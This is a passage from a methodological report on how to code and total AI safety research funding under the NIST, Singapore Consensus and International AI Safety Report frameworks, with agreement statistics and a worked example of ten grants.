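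Bengio explains in the foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that the team narrowed its scope after extensive consultation, because a rigorous assessment can be especially valuable at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high. The introduction adds that policymakers find it hardest to decide when to act where scientific understanding is most limited. These reasons, like the wish to complement other assessments, concern where the report can be most useful rather than what counts as safety.

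The note on scope gives slightly more support to a strict boundary. Bengio and colleagues quote the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, and mention misuse, control and cybersecurity. They add that the declaration also recognised broader impacts on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. An analyst could read this as separating safety risks from other impacts, but the word "particular" leaves room for safety risks elsewhere.

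In 2025 Bengio listed biased outputs, privacy violations, scams and fake intimate images among the harms that were already well established. The 2026 edition focuses on emerging risks but still covers scams and fake intimate images, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain which subjects stayed. It would be unwise to infer from the new contents page how the experts rank these problems.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report keeps some of the 2025 edition's material under new headings. The 2025 edition included deepfakes of real people among the harms to privacy. The 2026 edition covers non-consensual intimate images under AI-generated content and criminal activity, so a project to detect such images matches both editions. The 2026 edition also discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, as a risk to human autonomy. This is close to NIST's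 human-cognitive bias. A project that trains doctors to question a general-purpose model's suggestions could therefore fit both NIST's fairness characteristic and the 2026 report, even if it never compares patient groups.

Bias between groups and leaks of training data have no such replacement, so switching editions partway through a series of grants would make spending on these subjects seem to disappear from the safety total.

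### The ordered revision of the NIST framework

The NIST list may also change, because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. In August 2026 NIST said the revision was still in progress.

Applied literally, this instruction would barely change the seven characteristics. The chapter that defines them does not mention misinformation or climate change. It uses "equity" once, in the sentence on what fairness includes, and "diversity" once, in advice to seek input from a wider range of people. The instruction does not name fairness, bias or discrimination, so NIST could delete both words and keep the fairness characteristic, including its warnings about harmful bias and discrimination and its three categories of bias.

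NIST could also interpret the instruction more broadly. It would then be most likely to cut the passages on systemic bias and on systems that worsen existing disparities, since these are closest to what people usually mean by equity. Without them, the characteristic would cover mainly statistical errors and the way people use a system's output. A study of unrepresentative medical images would still fit, but a study of how past discrimination in lending affects a model might not.

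If NIST removed the fairness characteristic altogether, the all-seven reading would cover six characteristics, and its total would no longer include awards that concern only fairness. The safe-only and technical readings would stay the same. The instruction doesn't mention privacy or accountability.

NIST arrived at the seven characteristics through public consultation, whereas a shorter list would follow an instruction from the White House. The change would be evidence of government policy, but not of a change in what specialists consider trustworthy or safe.

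### Whether to count these components as safety

The case for counting privacy, fairness and accountability as safety starts with the International AI Safety Report, whose definitions of safety do not restrict the kind of harm. In 2025 Bengio applied this idea to discrimination, writing that because methods for reducing bias are imperfect, policymakers struggle to decide whether models are "safe enough to be deployed without threatening human or other rights". In a foreword to the report's 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in India's government, writes that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South. This is one government's view, not a finding of the experts, but it shows that not everyone uses the narrower meaning of safety.

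Bias and privacy failures can also cause the harms in NIST's definition of "safe". A healthcare tool that underestimates how ill some patients are can deprive them of treatment, and a chatbot that reveals where someone lives can help a violent former partner find them. These examples justify counting particular projects as safety research, but not all work on fairness or privacy. Most targeted advertising, for example, doesn't physically endanger anyone, even when it is intrusive.

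However, NIST lists privacy, fairness and accountability separately from "safe". Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus has a heading for privacy-preserving training or bias reduction for general-purpose AI. Absence from a list of priorities is limited evidence, but it carries some weight here because both are technical subjects within the agenda's scope.

The aims can also conflict. Both Singapore editions include research on monitoring users to catch people who misuse AI, and the 2026 edition extends it to users whom a chatbot may be harming psychologically. NIST's account of privacy, however, includes limits on observation. A single safety total that included everything would therefore combine funding for monitoring users with funding for limiting that monitoring. This is a reason against such a total, but not a decisive one, since NIST says that accuracy and robustness can conflict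 too, and both count under the technical reading.

Of the three, accountability has the strongest case for counting as AI safety. The Singapore Consensus lists audits, logs and provenance as technical safety research, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report covers several related practices. The case is weaker for work that only helps individuals challenge a decision. For privacy and fairness, direct support comes almost entirely from the 2025 International AI Safety Report and is limited to general-purpose AI. An analyst who counts privacy and fairness broadly should cite that edition or its definition of harm. An analyst who excludes them can cite NIST's definition of "safe", but not the 2026 report's lack of sections on them.

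The table lists the closest match for each kind of work, provided that the project also passes the tests of scope.

| Kind of work | NIST framework 1.0 | Singapore Consensus 2025 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2025 | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-preserving training | Privacy-enhanced | No heading | No heading | Technical methods for privacy | Outside the stated focus |
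| Preventing theft of personal training data | Privacy-enhanced; secure and resilient | No heading | No heading | Risks to privacy | Outside the stated focus, as privacy |
| Measuring AI's effects on privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Field tests | Field tests | Risks to privacy | Outside the stated focus |
| Reducing bias between groups | Fair; also valid and reliable if it concerns accuracy | No heading | No heading | Bias | Outside the stated focus |
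| Measuring AI's effects on inequality | Fair | Field tests | Field tests | Bias; labour market risks | Labour market impacts, in part |
| Balancing conflicting values | Fair, in part | Balancing competing preferences | Pluralistic and legal alignment | Bias, in part | No section |
| Reducing excessive trust in AI output | Fair, as human-cognitive bias | No heading | No heading | Reliability issues | Risks to human autonomy |
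| Audits by outsiders | Accountable and transparent | Secure evaluation infrastructure | System evaluations; secure evaluation infrastructure | Risk identification and assessment | Risk management practices |
| Logs and identities for AI agents | Accountable and transparent | Logging infrastructure; agent authentication | Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents | Monitoring and intervention | Technical safeguards and monitoring |
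| Identifying AI-generated content | Accountable and transparent | Data provenance | AI ecosystem monitoring | Monitoring and intervention | Building societal resilience |
| Helping people challenge a decision | Accountable and transparent | Explainability, in part | No heading | No section | No section |

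## Writing coding rules and testing whether coders agree

Deciding where one kind of work belongs in one document can take a paragraph of argument, but coders with several hundred abstracts to read need rules they can apply in a few minutes. Two coders applying the rules separately should usually reach the same answer. Analysts put these rules in a codebook, with worked examples.

### A decision procedure for each document

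All three procedures use the same four codes. "Match" means the grant counts as safety research under the document. "Outside scope" means the document does not cover that kind of system or work. "No match" means the document covers that kind of system or work but has no entry for the grant's topic. "Cannot tell" means the abstract leaves out a fact needed to apply the procedure.

For the Singapore Consensus, coders answer three questions in order:

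1. Is the system general-purpose, or would the method carry over to general-purpose systems? If neither, code "outside scope".
2. Is the work technical research with some aim besides better performance? If not, code "outside scope".
3. Does the work match a numbered heading in the chosen edition? If so, code "match" and write down the number. If not, code "no match".

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus has 25 headings at its lowest numbered level, so the list fits on a page. Coders also need the text under each heading, because some headings don't make clear what they cover. "Conventional Intervention", for example, covers off-switches and emergency response.

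The procedure for the International AI Safety Report starts the same way but then allows two routes to a match:

1. Is the system general-purpose, or would the method carry over? If neither, code "outside scope".
2. Does the project address a risk that the edition lists? If so, code "match" and record the risk.
3. Does the project develop or test a listed method of managing risk, with some harm in view? If so, code "match" and record the method. If the answers to questions 2 and 3 are both no, code "no match".

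Before coding starts, the analyst has to decide whether systemic risks such as job losses count.

NIST's framework needs only two questions:

1. Which of the seven characteristics does the project aim to improve? Record all of them and mark the main one.
2. Does the reading in force (safe-only, technical or all-seven) include any of them? If so, code "match". If not, code "no match".

Coders should answer only the first question. The analyst can then answer the second with a spreadsheet and get all three totals from one round of coding. This also prevents coders who want a larger or smaller total from adjusting their answers to suit the reading.

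### Abstracts that leave out the answer

Codebooks differ in how they treat doubtful cases. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies research papers and treats unclear ones as not about AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to screen conference papers and kept the doubtful ones, because a second stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but could not recover one already dropped. Without a second stage, ETO's rule would tend to lower the number of papers counted, while keeping doubtful papers would tend to raise it.

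A separate code for doubtful cases avoids this bias but makes agreement harder. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, had three people read 651 short statements of purpose from US tax filings, such as "Cancer research", and decide whether each described a grant for research. All three agreed on 77% of the texts when the choice was research or not, but on only 50% when "unclear" counted as a separate answer. One reader answered "unclear" for 16% of the texts and another for 25%.

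A codebook can reduce such differences by requiring coders to record the missing fact, for example "type of model not stated". Sometimes a coder has all the facts and still can't decide how a rule applies, as with a study of what governments can do to reduce AI risks. These cases need a separate flag, "rule unclear", so that the analyst can make one decision for all similar grants.

The analyst can then report the total as a range, leaving the "cannot tell" grants out of the low figure and including them in the high one. If the matching grants total $40 million and the "cannot tell" grants total $15 million, the range is $40 million to $55 million.

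### Where the system ends

Song and colleagues use the example of a filter against questions about biological weapons, which is development if the filter is part of the AI system and control if it is not. The filter is hard to classify because the 2025 edition gives coders conflicting guidance. Its glossary defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as content filters, so building the filter is development. However, its section on monitoring includes a classifier that screens a chatbot's answers before users see them, which puts a very similar project under control.

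The example's caption adds to the confusion because it describes the filter as an overlap between Area 2 (development) and Area 3 (control), but then assigns it to either Area 2 or Area 1 (risk assessment). This is probably a numbering error.

The grant counts wherever the coder sets the boundary, because the procedure requires a match with any one heading and the filter always has one. To keep the breakdown by area consistent, the codebook can include a rule that coders use the heading whose text names the technique. For filters, that heading is monitoring.

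Coders should judge a safeguard by the system it protects. Many filters are small classifiers that only sort text, so a coder who treated the filter as the system might call it narrow and stop at question 1, which could change the yes-or-no answer.

### Five tests of usability

A usable procedure should cover every grant, use categories that do not overlap, rely only on the grant's abstract, last from one edition to the next and be acceptable to other people.

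NIST's list has the best coverage because it applies to every kind of AI system, though it has no obvious place for research such as forecasting. The other two procedures classify many grants for research on narrow systems as out of scope. Those grants still get a code, but it gives an analyst little information about them.

Categories overlap within all three documents. NIST writes that its characteristics "influence each other". For example, security includes resilience, and resilience "relates to robustness", which NIST places under a different characteristic. In the 2025 Singapore edition, agent authentication appears under both robustness testing and ecosystem monitoring. The International AI Safety Report lists risks and methods separately, so a single project can easily match one of each. As with the filter, these overlaps make it harder to break grants down by category but don't affect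 the yes-or-no decision.

The two procedures that begin with the type of system are the hardest to apply to abstracts, because applicants often write only "deep learning". NIST's procedure skips that step, but "safe" is difficult to judge because an abstract about a medical device may not mention that a failure could injure someone.

The Singapore Consensus does worst on durability. Several of its numbers changed meaning within about a year:

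| Number | Heading in the 2025 edition | Heading in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Secure evaluation infrastructure | Downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction |
| 1.5 | Metrology for AI risk assessment | Secure evaluation infrastructure |
| 2.2.2 | Robustness | Truthfulness and honesty |
| 2.2.3 | Truthfulness and honesty | Avoiding hazardous capabilities |
| 2.2.5 | Avoiding hazardous capabilities | Building safer open-weight models |

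A grant coded "2.2.3" could therefore concern false statements or dangerous knowledge, depending on the edition. The analyst should choose one edition before coding, include its year in every code and use it for all grants, even if that means coding a 2019 award with a 2026 list. Mixing editions would make changes in the documents look like changes in funding. Recoding a sample under the other edition shows how much the choice of edition affects the results. The same rule applies to the International AI Safety Report and to NIST's framework.

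The Singapore procedure is easier to accept because specialists agreed that its headings are topics for AI safety research. An analyst who uses NIST's list has to defend their interpretation of it, because the total depends on that interpretation. Using the International AI Safety Report raises a similar problem, because its experts summarised evidence and did not decide which research counts as safety research.

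### From codes to a total

Whatever the procedure, the total is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i s_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the amount of grant $i$ and $s_i$ is its safety share, a number from 0 to 1. The choice between single, multiple and fractional coding determines how the analyst sets $s_i$.

Suppose a $600,000 project aims to make a model resist attacks, protect personal data and run faster. The analyst uses the technical reading of NIST's list, which includes security but not privacy.

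- In single coding, the coder chooses one main category. The project adds $600,000 if the coder chooses security and nothing otherwise.
- In multiple coding, the coder records every category that fits. One of them is security, so the project adds $600,000.
- In fractional coding, only the part of the money that goes to security counts. If the three aims share the money equally, the project adds $200,000.

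Coding a grant under more than one category can double-count its money in a breakdown. If the analyst lists the full amount of a $600,000 grant under both security and privacy, it appears as $1.2 million of spending. The number of projects in each category is still meaningful, but the dollar amounts can't be added across categories.

Fractional coding avoids this problem and is the best fit for measuring how much money goes to safety. However, the shares are hard to set because public records seldom show how a project divides its budget, and an equal split is only a convention. A rougher scale would better reflect this uncertainty. Silva's would adapt well to grants. It rated a paper's concern with safety or ethics as a side note, a co-equal goal or the primary goal, and a grant coder could give these levels shares of 0, 0.5 and 1.

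Random errors in the shares partly cancel out, but a consistent bias does not. If coders set every share 0.1 too high across 200 grants of $500,000, the total is $10 million too high. A coder who writes 0.75 instead of 0.25 for one $20 million institute award causes the same error. At least two people should code the largest awards.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-coder agreement is how often independent coders give the same grant the same code. Take an invented test in which two coders read 100 abstracts:

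| | Coder B includes | Coder B excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A includes** | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| **Coder A excludes** | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| **Total** | 38 | 62 | 100 |

They agree on 80 grants, so observed agreement is 0.80. But some of that agreement would happen even if they coded at random. If A included 42% of grants and B included 38%, with no connection between their choices, both would include a given grant with probability 0.42 × 0.38 and both would exclude it with probability 0.58 × 0.62. The sum of these, about 0.519, is the chance agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a fraction of the distance they could have gone:

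$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.519}{1 - 0.519} \approx 0.58,$$

where $P_o$ is observed agreement and $P_e$ is chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, which Silva also uses, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

Kappa does not measure how far a funding total could be wrong. If every grant in the example is worth $500,000, A's total is $21 million and B's is $19 million. The grants that both include total $15 million, and those that at least one includes total $25 million. A's and B's totals are close because most of their disagreements cancel out, which may not happen with grants of very different sizes.

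Kappa can be low even when coders nearly always agree, if one category is much rarer than the other. Suppose that under the safe-only reading each coder includes 6 of 100 grants, but only 2 of these are the same. They agree on 92 grants, mostly because both exclude 90. Chance agreement is 0.887, so kappa is only 0.29. Silva found a milder case, in which two language models agreed on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to pass, but kappa was 0.46 because 77% of the papers passed. Silva therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided categories and came to 0.79.

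In the safe-only example, AC1 would be about 0.91. For a funding total, the low kappa is the better warning, because the coders agreed on only 2 of the 10 grants that either would count. An analyst should report both measures and the table of raw counts.

Calculating kappa for each question shows which rules coders apply inconsistently, which a single kappa for the final code hides. *After the Award* (2026), a study of programmes that give academics access to frontier AI, reports kappa for each item across two coding passes of ten programmes. Kappa was 1.00 for plain facts such as how long access lasts, but 0.36 for who bears liability and 0.28 for whether the access granted fits its intended use. For one item, kappa was undefined because all ten programmes had the same code in both passes, which left no room for agreement beyond chance. Ten cases are too few for precise values, but the pattern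 suggests asking coders for facts wherever possible. For example, coders could be asked whether the abstract names a general-purpose model rather than whether the grant is relevant to advanced AI.

In Silva's study, the label for how central a concern was to a paper had the lowest kappa of those reported. Fractional coding depends on this kind of judgement, so totals from yes-or-no codes are likely to be more reproducible than totals from fractional shares, even though fractional shares are closer to what the analyst wants to know.

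Coders should work without seeing each other's answers, as Koomullil's readers did. When those readers judged whether each text was research or not, kappa for each pair was between 0.51 and 0.64. With "unclear" as a third answer, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.48. Some of this disagreement came from individual readers being inconsistent. When one of them reread 150 texts some weeks later, 75% got the same code.

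After a test, coders usually discuss their disagreements and rewrite the rules. They then need a fresh sample to measure agreement again, since they have already settled the answers for the old one. They should keep their original codes, because discussion can change the total. Koomullil's readers discussed the 152 texts they had disagreed on and reached a unanimous decision on every one. The resulting estimate of research funding was $13.49 billion, $2.20 billion more than the first reader's codes alone gave. Unanimity after discussion is also weaker evidence than agreement before it, since one reader can persuade the others.

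### Earlier attempts to classify AI safety research

Published classifications use people, keywords, citations and language models, often in combination. Their results depend heavily on the definition of safety.

ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. CSET staff applied drafts of this definition to research articles and revised it over several rounds. ETO then wrote simple labelling rules, many based on keywords, and kept those with a precision (the share of selected articles that were correct) of at least 74%. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles and trained a classifier on that set. The classifier now sorts the English-language AI articles in a collection that, according to ETO's *Documentation*, covers more than 280 million scholarly works.

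The definition includes explainability and undesired bias but leaves out most privacy-preserving machine learning. It also leaves out using AI to solve problems in other fields, such as detecting intruders in a computer network, although the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes AI for cyber defence. ETO says that the definition is deliberately broad and that its numbers are estimates. Those estimates can't show how much trustworthy-AI research is safety research, because ETO's *Who cares about trust?* presents the same kind of classifier as a way to track trustworthy-AI research.

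Silva used a much narrower definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. One language model selected 8,374 candidates from the titles and abstracts, and another confirmed 2,182 as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Silva's rules count resistance to attack as safety for language models but as reliability for narrow vision models. They count privacy-preserving training as ethics, but attacks that extract data from a language model as safety. ETO would probably classify a paper on gender bias in a hiring tool as safety research, while Silva would probably classify it as ethics.

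A second model from a different family repeated both stages on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of the decisions to keep or drop a paper, with a kappa of 0.89. One author then read the 131 cases in which the models disagreed and sided with the main model in 96 of them. This check could not detect papers that both models misclassified in the same way.

Koomullil's data suggest that this gap matters. Three language models and a rule-based program read 121,070 statements of purpose, and the language models disagreed on 20% of them. All three differed from the final human code on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. People should therefore check some of the grants on which the models agree.

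The disagreements also involved large sums of money. The three human readers agreed on texts carrying 91% of the $102.2 billion pool, but the remaining 9% is about $9 billion, and the total estimate for research funding was only $13.49 billion. That estimate changed by $3.93 billion depending on whose codes Koomullil used.

When time is limited, people can concentrate on grants that are both large and hard for the models to classify. In a simulated review of 100 texts, choosing texts by both dollars and how likely the prediction was to be wrong reduced the typical error in the total by 42%, compared with choosing by dollars alone. The reduction was between 9% and 36% when Koomullil judged the results by one reader's codes or by the majority's.

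*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports both precision and recall, so an analyst can correct a count for classification errors. Its cybersecurity classifier had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.75, so a fifth of the papers it selected were wrong and it missed a quarter of the right ones. These errors partly offset each other, and the count would be only about 6% too low. For papers on developing large language models, precision was 0.88 and recall was 1.0, which makes the count about 14% too high. Neither correction works for funding totals unless the misclassified grants are about the same size as the others.

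Some other methods transfer less well to grants. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* locates safety research by grouping papers that cite one another, but a new grant has no papers to group. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) offers a database and taxonomy of AI risks. Coders could use it to name the harm a project addresses, but not to decide whether the project is safety research. It also shares an author, Stephen Casper, with two of the three documents used to classify the grants, so it is not fully independent of them.

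*An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) is closer to grant coding because it uses language models to classify thousands of abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), though it studies the use of AI in medical research. None of these agreement figures measures how well people would agree on whether a grant is AI safety research, so an analyst still has to test that.

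### Why keywords are not enough

A keyword search takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but many of the relevant words have several meanings. Silva chose language models over keywords partly because "alignment" can mean matching up two images and "bias" can be a statistical term.

Grant abstracts pose a further problem because applicants echo the wording of the call. If a funder invites proposals on trustworthy AI, most applicants will use the word "trustworthy", including those who would have proposed the same project anyway. When the next call asks for "responsible" or "secure" AI, a search for "trustworthy" will show a fall in funding even if laboratories continue the same work. The paper on NIH grants cites evidence that promotional language in applications is associated with success, so applicants have good reason to tailor their wording to reviewers.

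Writing tools may make the wording even less informative. If applicants ask a chatbot to fit their text to a funding call, abstracts for different projects could use much the same vocabulary. Earlier studies found that words favoured by language models became more common in journal abstracts and peer reviews after the release of ChatGPT. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, looked for the same shift in 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation.

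Official vocabulary changes too. Aiken and colleagues warn that keyword searches "run the risk of going stale", and the US government's switch from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" is an extreme case. Even NIST's bulletin announcing its November 2026 draft on attacks never uses "AI". Adding "SI" to the search produces false matches, because it also stands for the international system of units and, if the search ignores capitals, matches the chemical symbol for silicon. Technical terms such as "machine learning", which the bulletin still uses, are safer.

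A broad keyword list can still help collect candidate grants, as long as someone reads the results. The codebook can then require evidence for each code. In Silva's study, the model had to copy the phrase that showed how a paper dealt with race before it chose a code for that topic. Grant coders could do the same for safety, but the phrase must describe the planned work. For example, "we will test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests after retraining" would qualify, but "We will develop trustworthy AI" would not because it doesn't describe what the researchers will do.

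## The same grants coded under each document

The same ten awards total from less than $1 million to $35 million under the procedures above, depending on the document. The coding was done for this report as an illustration. One coder read each project's published description once, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The awards were hand-picked to cover different kinds of work, so they cannot be used to estimate what any country spends on AI safety.

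Eight of the ten awards come from NSF, one from the European Research Council and one from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British research funder. Two awards for fairness research share one entry because their university published only a combined sum, which leaves nine entries. Totals are in dollars, converted at assumed round rates of $1.20 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound.

### A verification award that counts under every rule

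Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* is a $270,913 award that runs from December 2023 to November 2026. The researchers want to find out whether autonomous machines with learned components will stay safe in unfamiliar surroundings. They plan to develop "probabilistic star temporal logic", a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time when some of its behaviour is uncertain. An engineer might use such a language to require that a car stay at least a metre from any cyclist with a probability of at least 99.9%. Software then checks the neural networks against the rule and gives either a yes-or-no answer or a numerical measure of safety. The team will test its tools on small self-driving cars and in a simulator.

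The project clearly aims to improve "safe", one of the characteristics on NIST's list, because the hazard described in its abstract is "collisions to other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians". Its verification work also fits "valid and reliable". The award therefore counts under all three documents.

The Singapore Consensus is harder to apply because the test cars are narrow systems, so the award passes only if the method would carry over to general-purpose AI. There is a reasonable case that it would, since the language describes deep neural networks rather than road traffic and the researchers also expect to use it in robotics and industrial automation. Both editions list verifying safety properties as a research problem. The project is clearly technical and has an aim besides better performance, so the code is "match" under both editions.

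By the same argument, the award passes the system test in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Verification is one of the report's technical safeguards and the abstract names a harm, so the award matches this report too.

However, the abstract never mentions a general-purpose model. A coder who required one would exclude the award under both the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, and count it only under the three NIST readings.

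The amount excludes the money that went to Augusta's partner, the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. The grant also pays for school outreach and new teaching material, which a strict fractional coder would subtract.

### An interpretability award that divides the documents

In 2024 NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Academic researchers can rarely examine the internals of the largest language models, because the companies that own them usually sell access only to the outputs. NDIF will give researchers access to advanced models on a platform that "reveals the systems' internal computations". The university will also study the long-term effects of AI on society.

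The platform clearly meets the system test because large language models are general-purpose. It is meant to show how models work, which is an aim besides better performance. It matches "Interpretability" in the 2025 Singapore Consensus and "Understanding system behavior and cognition" in the 2026 edition. Some users may use the platform for capability research, but the same is true of most scientific instruments.

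NIST places this work under "explainable and interpretable", so it counts only under the all-seven reading. NSF's announcement mentions none of the dangers in NIST's definition of "safe", so the project isn't coded as "safe" too, although looking inside a model could expose a hidden danger. The safe-only and technical readings therefore exclude a project that the Singapore Consensus clearly includes.

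The grant is coded "cannot tell" under the International AI Safety Report. The report lists interpretability as a safeguard, but the procedure also requires a grant to address some harm, and "societal impacts" could be good or bad. A sentence in the grant description about finding deceptive behaviour, for example, would change the code to a match and add $9 million to the total.

### The other awards

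From April 2024 to March 2026, NSF paid $50,000 for a project on software that slows trains before they collide or run past the track they have permission to use. The software is "mathematically proven to be safe" with computer-checked proofs, so the award counts under all three NIST readings.

It is out of scope for the other documents, even though the technique resembles Augusta's. The researchers expect the technology to work in cars and robots, but these would usually be narrow systems too. The grant comes from I-Corps, an NSF programme that helps scientists find commercial uses for their inventions. The project is meant to "assess the translation potential" of software built on earlier research, so it also fails the Singapore Consensus's work test. NIST's procedure has no work test, so even its narrowest reading counts a market study as safety spending.

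**Control of generative models.** NSF's *Controlling Generative Models* award provides $594,753 to deal with unpredictable output from chatbots and image generators. Its code under every document depends on the abstract's example of a medical chatbot that provides "incorrect health information". False statements come under "Truthfulness and honesty" in both Singapore editions and under "Reliability challenges" in the International AI Safety Report. Bad medical advice endangers health, so the award also passes NIST's safe-only reading. It would have failed that reading if the abstract had mentioned only illogical pictures.

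**Privacy-preserving learning.** Hospitals can use federated learning to train a shared model without pooling patient records. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting model updates. NSF is paying $366,660 from October 2025 to September 2028 for FLTest, a system that tests models trained this way. FLTest "verifies model privacy and robustness" when the participants' data differ.

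FLTest counts under NIST's technical reading because of the word "robustness". Without that word, it would probably have counted only under the all-seven reading, as a privacy project. Under the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, it is coded "cannot tell", because the description does not identify the models or explain what they should be robust against.

**Explainability.** ADIX, funded by a 2021 grant, is an Imperial College London project on AI that justifies its output in the form of an argument. According to the university's *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible*, the project's "interactive explanations" should work with many kinds of AI, and the project will use people's feedback on the explanations to improve the output. The researchers will test the approach in experiments, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

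ADIX matches "Interpretability" in the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus. Its code under the 2026 edition is "cannot tell", because that edition has no entry for explainability and the description does not show whether the researchers will use explanations to correct harmful behaviour. The code is also "cannot tell" under the International AI Safety Report, for the same reason as NDIF. ADIX counts under the all-seven reading of NIST.

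The public abstract for UKRI's *University of Durham and Caspian Learning Limited*, a £118,520 grant towards a project costing £176,895, is one sentence about narrating "explained machine learning decisions" in a regulated and sensitive field. That is enough to code the grant under NIST's all-seven reading. To code it under the other documents, a coder would need to know the type of model, the field and whether anyone will check that the explanations are true.

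**Fairness.** The University of Maryland received the two fairness awards in 2022. The university's *Researchers Work to Make Artificial Intelligence Genuinely Fair* puts their combined value at $1.6 million, from NSF and Amazon. NSF lists one as a project on fair decisions in graduate admissions and the other as one on "Accessible and Reliable Machine Translation".

Selecting students and translating text are each a single kind of task, so both projects are out of scope for the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report. Both count under NIST's all-seven reading. Only the translation project counts under the technical reading, because of the word "Reliable". The university does not divide the $1.6 million between the two projects, so the code for the pair under that reading is "cannot tell".

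TRAILS, the mixed centre, is by far the largest award at $20 million. In the abstract, the University of Maryland objects that current AI systems are "not created in a way that is transparent" and that they harm communities excluded from their development. These objections fit NIST's characteristics of accountability and fairness, so the award counts under the all-seven reading. It does not count under the other two readings because the abstract has nothing specific about reliability, security or physical danger.

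TRAILS could be inside or outside the Singapore Consensus's agenda. The abstract does not identify the type of AI, and the institute combines technical research with policy research, which the Consensus excludes. The International AI Safety Report does not exclude policy research, but the abstract still does not identify the type of AI or the particular risk, so the code is "cannot tell" under all three editions.

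### The codes side by side

The first table gives the amounts and the words that did most to decide the codes. A dash marks a missing date.

| Award | Amount | Date | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | $20,000,000 | May 2023 | "not created in a way that is transparent" |
| NDIF | $9,000,000 | 2024 | "reveals the systems' internal computations" |
| ADIX | €2,500,000 | 2021 | "interactive explanations" |
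| Maryland fairness pair | $1,600,000 | 2022 | "Fair Decision Making"; "Reliable Machine Translation" |
| Controlling Generative Models | $594,753 | – | "incorrect health information" |
| FLTest | $366,660 | October 2025 to September 2028 | "verifies model privacy and robustness" |
| Augusta verification | $270,913 | December 2023 to November 2026 | "collisions to other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians" |
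| Durham and Caspian | £118,520 | – | "explained machine learning decisions" |
| Train control | $50,000 | April 2024 to March 2026 | "mathematically proven to be safe" |

| Award | Singapore 2025 | Singapore 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | NIST safe-only | NIST technical | NIST all-seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No match | No match | Match |
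| NDIF | Match | Match | Cannot tell | No match | No match | Match |
| ADIX | Match | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No match | No match | Match |
| Maryland fairness pair | Outside scope | Outside scope | Outside scope | No match | Cannot tell | Match |
| Controlling Generative Models | Match | Match | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| FLTest | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No match | Match | Match |
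| Augusta verification | Match | Match | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Durham and Caspian | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No match | No match | Match |
| Train control | Outside scope | Outside scope | Outside scope | Match | Match | Match |

Only two of the nine entries count under every rule, and together they are worth less than $900,000.

### The totals and how easily they move

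The next table gives the totals in millions of dollars, as ranges from matches alone to matches plus "cannot tell" awards.

| Rule | All awards | Without TRAILS | With TRAILS coded fractionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | 12.87 to 33.39 | 12.87 to 13.39 | 12.87 to 20.05 |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | 9.87 to 33.39 | 9.87 to 13.39 | 9.87 to 20.05 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 0.87 to 33.39 | 0.87 to 13.39 | 0.87 to 20.05 |
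| NIST safe-only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| NIST technical | 1.28 to 2.88 | 1.28 to 2.88 | 1.28 to 2.88 |
| NIST all-seven | 35.04 | 15.04 | 35.04 |

The highest dollar total is about 40 times the lowest. The gap in the number of entries is much smaller, with two matches under the International AI Safety Report and nine under NIST's all-seven reading. Most of the dollar difference comes from TRAILS and NDIF, which account for $29 million of the $35 million.

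Without TRAILS, the largest award, the all-seven total falls by more than half, and the highest total is about 17 times the lowest. The range for the 2025 Singapore Consensus narrows to almost nothing because the remaining "cannot tell" awards are small. The range for the International AI Safety Report stays wide because of NDIF and ADIX.

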